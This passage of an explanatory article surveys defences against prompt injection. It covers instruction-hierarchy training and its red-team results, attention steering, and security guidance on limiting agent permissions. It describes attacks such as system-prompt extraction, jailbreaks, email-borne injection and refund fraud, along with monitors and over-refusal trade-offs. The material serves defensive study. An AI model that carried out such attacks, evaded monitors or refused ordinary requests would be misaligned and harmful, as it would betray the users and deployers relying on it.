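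For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on general data only. The hierarchy examples improved robustness by up to 63%, with the largest gain in resisting attempts to extract the system prompt. They also improved robustness by up to 34% against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including jailbreaks, password extraction and injections through tools other than a web browser. The two copies scored similarly on general language tests.

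The prompt in this experiment was a system message that ranked the sources of instructions. It told the model to disregard lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, and to keep the message and any passwords secret. Training made the model much more robust than this message did. In some tests, the trained model did best when it also had the message. The 63% and 34% figures compare training with a baseline that had neither training nor the message, so they don't show how much more training helped than the message did.

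Wallace and colleagues conclude that the model had internalised the hierarchy. The jailbreak result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they put the jailbreaks in the system message, the highest-ranked position. Learning to rank sources would not by itself make a model resist instructions placed there. The training probably also taught the model to resist text that resembled an attack. It refused more often than the comparison model when harmless requests looked like jailbreaks, and when users asked innocent questions about its system prompt, such as whether it had a browser.

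### How IH-Challenge works

The 2024 researchers expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks and planned to train them against stronger attacks. Guo and colleagues did this with IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks that OpenAI released in March 2026. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

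The tasks follow the paper's formal priority rule, under which a lower-ranked constraint counts only if it is compatible with all higher-ranked ones. For example, if a system message requires every reply to be in JSON, a structured data format, the model should include the word "kiwi" when the user asks for it but ignore a request for plain English sentences.

The formula treats each role's instructions as a single set. Read literally, it would drop both of the user's requests if they came together, because no JSON reply can both include "kiwi" and be in plain English. A sensible assistant would still include "kiwi", so in practice a model has to apply the rule to each instruction separately.

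OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which announced the dataset, describes three problems with this kind of training. A model can rank the instructions correctly and still fail because the task is hard. A language model acting as the grader can make mistakes. And a model can earn high scores by refusing everything suspicious.

To avoid the first two problems, the researchers kept the tasks simple and graded replies with short programs. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and its own grading program. Because a reply's correctness depends only on the higher-ranked instruction, the researchers could prepare the program before they knew what the attack would contain. They used a language model to generate the tasks, tested each program on sample replies that should pass or fail, and reviewed the results by hand.

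Guo and colleagues give an example of the judging errors they wanted to avoid. A system message told a model to label the sentiment of a text as "positive", "negative" or "neutral", in lower case, and a lower-ranked message asked for a capital letter. The model answered in lower case, but a language model acting as judge wrongly marked the attack as successful. Training with that judge would have penalised the model for obeying the system message.

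There are four kinds of task:

- following a single rule, such as never revealing a PIN
- following two to six such rules at once
- extracting something from a message, such as the last city it mentions, and giving it in a strict format
- answering a harmless request that looks forbidden, where a refusal counts as failure

The fourth kind is meant to keep the model from refusing everything. For example, a model that guards a secret PIN might receive a request for a made-up PIN to use in testing. The attacker rewrites the request to make it look like a conflict, and the model has to recognise that it isn't one.

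A second model, with no safety guardrails, writes the lower-ranked messages during training. It reads the higher-ranked rule, writes a message, and tries it on the current version of the model being trained. The grading program reports whether the attack worked. The attacker then revises its message, up to a fixed number of tries, and submits a final version for use in training. The attacker model never changes, but its attacks become harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

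Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks that seek harmful content because no simple program can check whether an answer is harmful. Any improvement on those requests must therefore carry over from tasks about PINs, banned words and formats.

### Results on GPT-5 Mini

The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks, along with a small set of general ones meant to preserve its other abilities, and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. Across 16 tests of the hierarchy, average robustness rose from 84.1% for the original model to 94.1% for GPT-5 Mini-R, cutting the average failure rate by about 63%.

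The gains varied a lot, partly because GPT-5 Mini already scored 98% or 99% on a game about protecting a password. Robustness rose from 76% to 91% on TensorTrust, a collection of attacks from another online game, when the user contradicted the developer, and from 82% to 89% on RealGuardrails' handwritten cases. On OpenAI's own set of conflicts between system and developer messages, both models scored 86%, so the training had no measurable effect when a business customer, who writes the developer message, tries to override the model provider.

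The test most relevant to safety prompts used sensitive conversations representative of those on ChatGPT. For each category of forbidden content, such as harassment or personal data, the researchers put a safety policy in the system prompt. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% with GPT-5 Mini to 0.7% with the trained model, GPT-5 Mini-R. The trained model was safer even when both models had the same policy. Adding the policy to GPT-5 Mini-R also substantially improved its safety and largely preserved its helpfulness. A single policy covering all the categories produced the same improvement as the separate ones.

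The researchers also repeated the training without some of the tasks. A higher score is better in every column, including the one for over-refusal.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without harmless lookalikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Without harmless lookalikes or single rules | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

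The safety scores imply more unsafe behaviour than the 0.7% figure, so they evidently use a different average, but the rows can still be compared with each other. Leaving out the harmless lookalikes slightly improved robustness and safety but lowered helpfulness by 16 points. A developer who measured only attacks would have chosen the version that refused too much. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar trade-off when they changed system prompts, and training without the right tasks can evidently also make a model more likely to refuse.

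The 95.0% score for over-refusal is the average of two tests. GPT-5 Mini-R scored 100% on the test built from IH-Challenge's own tasks, up from 79%, but it had trained on very similar tasks. On the TensorTrust version, its score fell from 91% to 90%. The training seems to have left over-refusal on unfamiliar tasks about the same.

GPT-5 Mini-R resisted every prompt injection in a fixed internal set, while the original model resisted 44%. The attacks were similar to one that OpenAI had demonstrated on an older version of its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. Neither test let the attacker adapt to the model. The original GPT-5 Mini had also resisted every fixed attack in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, but adaptive search then found attacks that worked.

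A model that obeys the system prompt over the user may still be vulnerable to instructions in tool outputs. Laddha and colleagues note that, in IH-Benchmark, strong compliance with the system prompt over the user did not predict how well a model resisted conflicting instructions in tool outputs. OpenAI's gains on conflicts between the system prompt and the user are therefore weak evidence that an agent reading strangers' email would resist instructions in it.

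### Human and automated attackers

Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers in the United States to test GPT-5 Mini-R against people who could revise their attacks. Each worked on ten pairings of a model with one of IH-Challenge's 19 types of single-rule task. The bounty for each pairing, usually $510, went to the workers who broke it, which gave them a reason to keep trying and not to share their methods.

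| Model | Cases | Average attempts per case | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R with output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

Robustness to these attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, even though people made more attempts against the trained model. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. This is much stronger evidence than results on a fixed list of attacks. But the workers aimed their new attacks at types of task the model had practised during training, such as following rules about PINs and banned words, so a deployer's unusual rule might hold less well.

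The remaining 12% is also more serious than it sounds. Each case appears to be one person working on one type of task, so about 14 people attacked each type. If each had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one person would succeed on about 82% of the types. The real share would be lower if most of the successes were on a few weak types. But a popular product has far more than 14 users, and any of them who finds a working attack can publish it.

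The output monitor in the last row is a second copy of the model. It reads the conversation and checks whether the reply follows the hierarchy, and the researchers counted an attack as failed if the monitor flagged the reply. Workers broke about 31 cases without the monitor and 19 with it. That difference could be due to chance, and the workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored model.

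A test with an automated attacker gives more evidence that the monitor helps. The researchers took a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails and trained it to break GPT-5 Mini-R, which stayed fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually. With the monitor in place, the attacker succeeded less often and improved much more slowly. The researchers suggest training the attacker and defender at the same time, which might prevent the attacker from pulling ahead, but they haven't tested this.

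### Defensive prompts on a trained model

Guo and colleagues also tested whether standard defenses still help after the training. Two of them change the prompt: one adds a statement of the hierarchy to the system prompt, and the other, a form of sandwiching, repeats the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked message. The other defenses use a second model to check the reply, rewrite it, or choose the best of four replies.

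On the original GPT-5 Mini, most of the measures worked. Sandwiching and rewriting improved robustness with only a slight loss of general ability. On GPT-5 Mini-R, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of ability, and some measures reduced both. Copying a defensive prompt from an older model to a newer one could therefore make the newer model less useful and no safer, or even less safe.

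In the 2024 experiment, giving the trained model a statement of the hierarchy sometimes produced the best result. The models and tests are different, but the value of such a statement may shrink as training improves, because GPT-5 Mini-R has already learned in training to do what the statement says.

A safety policy is different because it gives the model rules it might not otherwise apply. That may be why the policy still helped GPT-5 Mini-R so much when the general measures helped so little. If so, hierarchy training would make the shop agent's rule about other customers' records more valuable, and a sentence insisting that customers must not override that rule less valuable. Nobody has compared the two kinds of text on the same tasks, so this explanation is tentative.

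### Costs and independence

The training made GPT-5 Mini slightly worse as a chatbot. On a private set of questions typical of economically valuable work, its replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%. A score meant to reflect users' preferences about style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Results on difficult science and mathematics questions barely changed.

OpenAI lists these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", but the 2026 paper reports slight regressions in the two chat measures. The cause is uncertain because the paper compares GPT-5 Mini-R only with the original GPT-5 Mini, and additional training of any kind could account for some of the loss. The 2024 experiment instead compared the trained model with one that had received similar fine-tuning without the hierarchy examples.

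OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini-R, ran the evaluations and wrote several of the tests, some of which are private. Outsiders can train other models on the published tasks, but they can't test GPT-5 Mini-R because it is an internal model. The scores also describe the model alone. A released agent may also have filters, restricted permissions and requests for the user's approval, and its attack success rate would measure the model and these defenses together.

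Tests by other researchers on open models also favour training over a prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) compared the two on IHEval, along with the paper's own method, V-Steer. The training method in the table is HieraCRO, which a different group developed. The scores measure how often models followed the higher-ranked instruction when instructions conflicted.

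| Model | No defence | Prompt stating the hierarchy | Training | V-Steer | V-Steer with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42.8% | 40.7% | 65.2% | 63.8% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.1% | 25.4% | 52.5% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 14.8% | 41.8% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 14.4% | 46.5% | 38.3% | 47.6% |

The prompt made all three Qwen models slightly worse and helped Llama by only 3 points. Training improved every model by 22 to 35 points. These are small, older models, and even the best still broke the hierarchy in about a third of the conflicts.

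Other results in the paper show that the type of training matters. The researchers tested models trained on Mu and colleagues' RealGuardrails data, which was built from real system prompts. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on example replies raised its score on IHEval's safety conflicts from 11.0% to 61.2%. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies lowered the score to 20.7%, although the model had become much better at following ordinary rules.

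### Strengthening the system prompt without retraining

V-Steer changes how much the system prompt influences a reply while leaving the model's parameters alone. In each attention head, the attention weight αₜ scales a value vector, vₜ, which is a list of numbers that carries token t's information. V-Steer multiplies the value vectors by a factor mₜ, so the head's output becomes

o = Σ αₜ mₜ vₜ

By default, the multiplier mₜ is 3.5 for the system's instruction, 0.25 for the user's conflicting instruction and 1 for everything else. If a head gives a weight of 0.02 to a token in the system's instruction and 0.08 to one in the user's, the effective weights become 0.07 and 0.02. The method changes the weights only in heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first token of the reply. It builds on the measurements in *Who is In Charge?*, which compared the two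 contributions across the whole model.

On the short prompts from *Control Illusion*, V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the system's instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Adding a sentence of emphasis to the system message instead raised compliance by only about 4 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues found that this sentence hardly changed which attention heads favoured the user's text, which may explain its small effect.

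V-Steer adds only about 1% to the time to generate each token, far less than IHDec, because it makes its change once, before the model starts to reply. However, the software must first locate the conflicting instructions. A simpler version avoids this step by strengthening the whole system message and weakening the whole user message, including the user's task. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version cut the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. With a milder setting, MMLU fell only to 64.2%, while compliance with the system's instruction rose to 60.6%.

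V-Steer can also lower scores when the user's instruction agrees with the system's. In those cases, Llama's scores changed little on most tasks but fell by about 8 points in the two safety categories. Like IHDec, V-Steer requires access to the model's internal calculations. The published tests used fixed conflicts, so they don't show how V-Steer would perform against an attacker who revised each attempt.

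## What security guidance tells deployers

Most deployers use a model through an API, so they can't retrain it or adjust its internal calculations. They write its system prompt and control the software around it, including the databases it searches and the payment systems it calls. Security organisations and model developers largely agree that this software should enforce any rule an attacker has a reason to break, but they agree less about how much to leave to the prompt.

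### An agent that should show only permitted records

The shop's problem is almost exactly the one covered in September 2026 guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute (which trains security staff) and three AWS security specialists. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* opens with an example in which a company's system prompt tells an agent to show users only what they are cleared to see, and someone talks the agent into showing more. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend limiting the database query to the user's permissions instead of relying on the prompt.

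Suppose a customer logs in to the shop and asks for her neighbour's orders. If the only safeguard is a rule in the prompt, the agent may search for the neighbour's address using a database account that can read every order. The neighbour's records are then in the model's input, and the customer will see them if the model includes them in its reply.

Microsoft's *Safety system messages* includes a sample rule of this kind, requiring the model to always respect the access rights of the user making the request. The model can't apply that rule unless the software also specifies those rights. Microsoft offers the rule as an example of how to phrase instructions and warns on the same page that attackers can bypass system messages.

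In the second design, the search tool takes the customer's number from her login and adds it to every query:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = [number from the login] AND address = [address the model asked for]

The search for the neighbour's address now returns nothing, so the agent can't fetch the record even if the customer persuades it to help. Even GPT 5.4 occasionally broke disclosure rules on IH-Benchmark, but the query never returns the neighbour's record unless the code has a bug or someone has set the permissions wrongly.

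The customer number has to come from the login. If the model fills it in, a customer can get the model to enter her neighbour's number, and the design is no safer than relying on the system prompt. Help Net Security's *Engineering trust*, by a security lead for Fitbit's health coach, recommends that every action an agent takes carry the identity of the user who started it. Rittenhouse and Johnson add that the software should filter results before they reach the model, because the model can't leak data it never receives.

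This still leaves an opening for indirect injection. While the agent works for the customer, it has her permissions, so a stranger's email could get it to send her records to the stranger. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which passes on a proposal that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The agent would then lose access to the customer's records while it handled the stranger's email. But it also couldn't look up her order when a courier wrote to ask about her parcel, so the protection makes the agent less useful.

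AWS has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells tools for monitoring agents. The SANS Institute also lists AWS as the sponsor of its session at the accompanying event. But a company can limit a database query without buying those tools, and the NCSC, which has nothing to sell, gives similar advice.

### Probabilistic and deterministic controls

A probabilistic control lowers the chance of failure, while a deterministic control uses a fixed rule in ordinary software to block an action whatever the model outputs. A system prompt is probabilistic because, as AWS's *Agentic security* points out, the same input can produce an acceptable response once and a violation the next time. Microsoft (2025) uses both kinds of control in its own products. Hardened system prompts and Spotlighting make injections less likely to work, and deterministic blocks stop known methods of sending data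 out.

Let p be the chance that an attacker gets the model to attempt an action, and q the chance that the surrounding software then allows it. The attack succeeds with probability p × q. A defensive prompt lowers p, but an attacker who can revise and repeat attempts may push p close to 1. The limited query sets q to zero for the neighbour's record, so an attack on that record fails whatever the value of p.

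David C argues that deployers can't expect a complete fix inside the model. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the typed text. A language model has no such separation, because it reads everything as one sequence of tokens.

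He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges for them. He therefore advises deployers to limit what the whole system can do, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. His argument is based on how current models work and isn't a proof, and he says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. His view fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 Mini-R, which human attackers could still break after training.

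A control outside the model can still be probabilistic. Anthropic suggests using a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to screen messages and tool outputs, but that model can also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes checks by a reviewing model as advisory and warns against relying on them alone to stop anything that must never happen automatically. Human approval combines a deterministic control with a probabilistic one. Software can reliably hold a payment until someone approves it, but that person may approve without reading the details.

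AWS describes a deterministic "security box" that all of an agent's contact with the outside world passes through. It expects that specialised agents may eventually replace some of the box's fixed rules, which would make those parts probabilistic.

Deterministic rules also fail when the people writing them overlook a case, and they fail every time that case occurs. Microsoft's blocks, for example, cover only known methods of sending data out. Default-deny, which the AWS and SANS authors consider the most important design pattern for securing agents, reduces this problem. A program separate from the model checks each tool call and refuses it unless a rule allows it. If a developer forgets to write a rule for a new tool, the agent can't use the tool, which is inconvenient but safe.

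### Which harms fixed rules can prevent

Fixed rules work best where harm requires an action that software can recognise, such as reading a record, making a payment or sending a message, and poorly where the harm comes from the meaning of a reply.

| Harm | What software can enforce | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another person's records | Queries limited to the user's permissions | The agent leaks the user's own records |
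| Paying out money | Caps and approved payees | An attacker collects payments below the cap |
| Sending data to an attacker | Approved recipients, or confirmation by the user | The agent sends something harmful to an approved recipient |
| Harmful text in a chat reply | Blocks on exact strings | The agent expresses the same content in other words |

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a human support worker who can give refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to lie successfully, so separate systems limit how much the worker can pay out. If the shop capped refunds at $50 per order, an attacker with 20 orders could take at most $1,000, even if the agent believed every false claim, whereas an instruction to be careful with refunds would set no maximum. Google has published a refund agent that applies the same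 principle through deterministic checks outside the model, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*.

An agent can cause problems even when it stays under a spending cap. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be allowed, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

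OpenAI's ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url that checks whether information from a conversation would be sent to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI reports that most known attacks of this kind fail earlier because the model refuses, though it gives no rates. Approving outgoing messages doesn't limit what the agent has already read, so OpenAI advises limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send.

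Harmful text in a chat reply is harder to block because the agent must be able to write replies. Software can recognise a credit card number by its format, but no simple rule can recognise every fraudulent letter or dangerous set of instructions. The shop could allow only replies its staff had written in advance, but would then lose most of the benefit of using a language model.

Google Cloud recommends content filters that run independently of its Gemini models and block replies that meet set criteria. Such a filter gives the deployer another chance to catch a harmful reply. xAI didn't have this second check for hacking requests when it relied on Grok 4's training and prompt. But a filter that judges meaning can be wrong, so it is also a probabilistic control.

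### Why secrets don't belong in the system prompt

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, advises deployers to treat the system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes what an attacker could learn from a leaked prompt:

- passwords, access keys and details of the systems behind the agent
- internal rules, such as a bank's limit of $5,000 in transactions per day
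- the requests that the model has instructions to refuse
- user roles and what each role can do

A leaked key is usually the most serious of these. An attacker can use it to reach a database without going through the agent, so restrictions on the agent's behaviour no longer help. The software that runs the tool should hold the key and never show it to the model. OpenAI likewise advises keeping credentials out of the model's input and replacing long-lived ones with keys that expire quickly.

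Leaking the transaction limit matters much less if the payment system enforces it, and the bank could then even publish the limit. The leak is dangerous only if the model is responsible for rejecting larger transfers, because the attacker then knows which rule to persuade it to ignore. More generally, OWASP says the main risk is that a company has stored secrets in the wrong place or relied on a model for authorisation, and the leak merely exposes the mistake. Attackers can also work out many of a prompt's rules without seeing it, by sending messages and watching what the model refuses.

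A prompt can leak without any attack on the model. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, a web application for using language models. When an ordinary user logged in, the application sent the administrator's system prompts to the user's browser as part of a routine request. Training the model to keep its prompt secret couldn't have prevented this. Deployers can still tell a model not to reveal its prompt, as Anthropic's sample text does, but they should write the prompt assuming that attackers will read it.

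### What developers still recommend putting in the prompt

Model developers still recommend defensive prompts alongside other controls. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests that deployers state their company's rules and tell Claude how to refuse requests that break them. For agents, it recommends a policy of reporting instructions found in outside text rather than following them. Anthropic also advises deployers to limit the agent's access and test it with documents that contain injected instructions, but it gives no figures for how much any of these measures helps.

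Anthropic and OpenAI give different advice on where to put outside text. Anthropic says to put it only in tool results, never in ordinary user messages, because it trained Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, an older guide, says to pass untrusted input through user messages and keep it out of developer messages. Both keep outside text out of the highest-ranked instructions, but a deployer who switches models may need to move the text as well as reword the prompt.

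OpenAI's advice also seems to have changed. The older guide calls clear policies and examples in the prompt the best way to prevent mistakes such as an agent offering a refund it shouldn't. The August 2026 guide warns that "instructions alone are a weak defense". Part of the difference is that the older guide is about agents that misunderstand a policy or an ambiguous request, while the newer one is about hostile text hidden in a code repository. A prompt can do a lot to prevent misunderstandings because an honest customer isn't searching for wording that defeats it.

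OWASP goes further and advises against using system prompts to control behaviour wherever an outside system can do so. That is good advice for permissions, but less convincing for the content of replies, where the outside system may also misjudge meaning. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that a filter can block a bad reply but doesn't steer the model towards a good one. Google recommends system instructions for brand guidelines and nuanced content policies, but warns that motivated attackers may still get past them and suggests adding filters.

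Some useful rules are easy to write in a prompt but hard to write in code. Microsoft's example prompt for a customer-service assistant forbids comparisons with competitors and legal, medical or financial advice, and gives the assistant a reply to use when it doesn't know the answer. Database permissions can't express these rules. A prompt also costs little, and a deployer can change it quickly if a company recalls a product or a new scam appears.

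A defensive prompt can also make the other layers work better. Suppose 1,000 emails containing injections reach an agent in a month, and each injection that succeeds triggers a request for the user's approval. If a prompt cuts the success rate from 30% to 5%, users see 50 requests instead of 300 and are less likely to approve them out of habit. David C recommends marking outside text to make attacks harder, though he thinks no such technique can stop them completely. He notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls can give the deployer an early warning.

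Deployers have to weigh these benefits against over-refusal, which Microsoft lists as a limitation of safety prompts. Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* advises adding one instruction at a time and testing it with ordinary, borderline and hostile requests, but a short test can miss rare failures. If 1% of independent attacks succeed, a deployer who tries 20 has an 82% chance of seeing none work. The limited query is easier to check because a developer can run it directly with the neighbour's address and confirm that it returns nothing.
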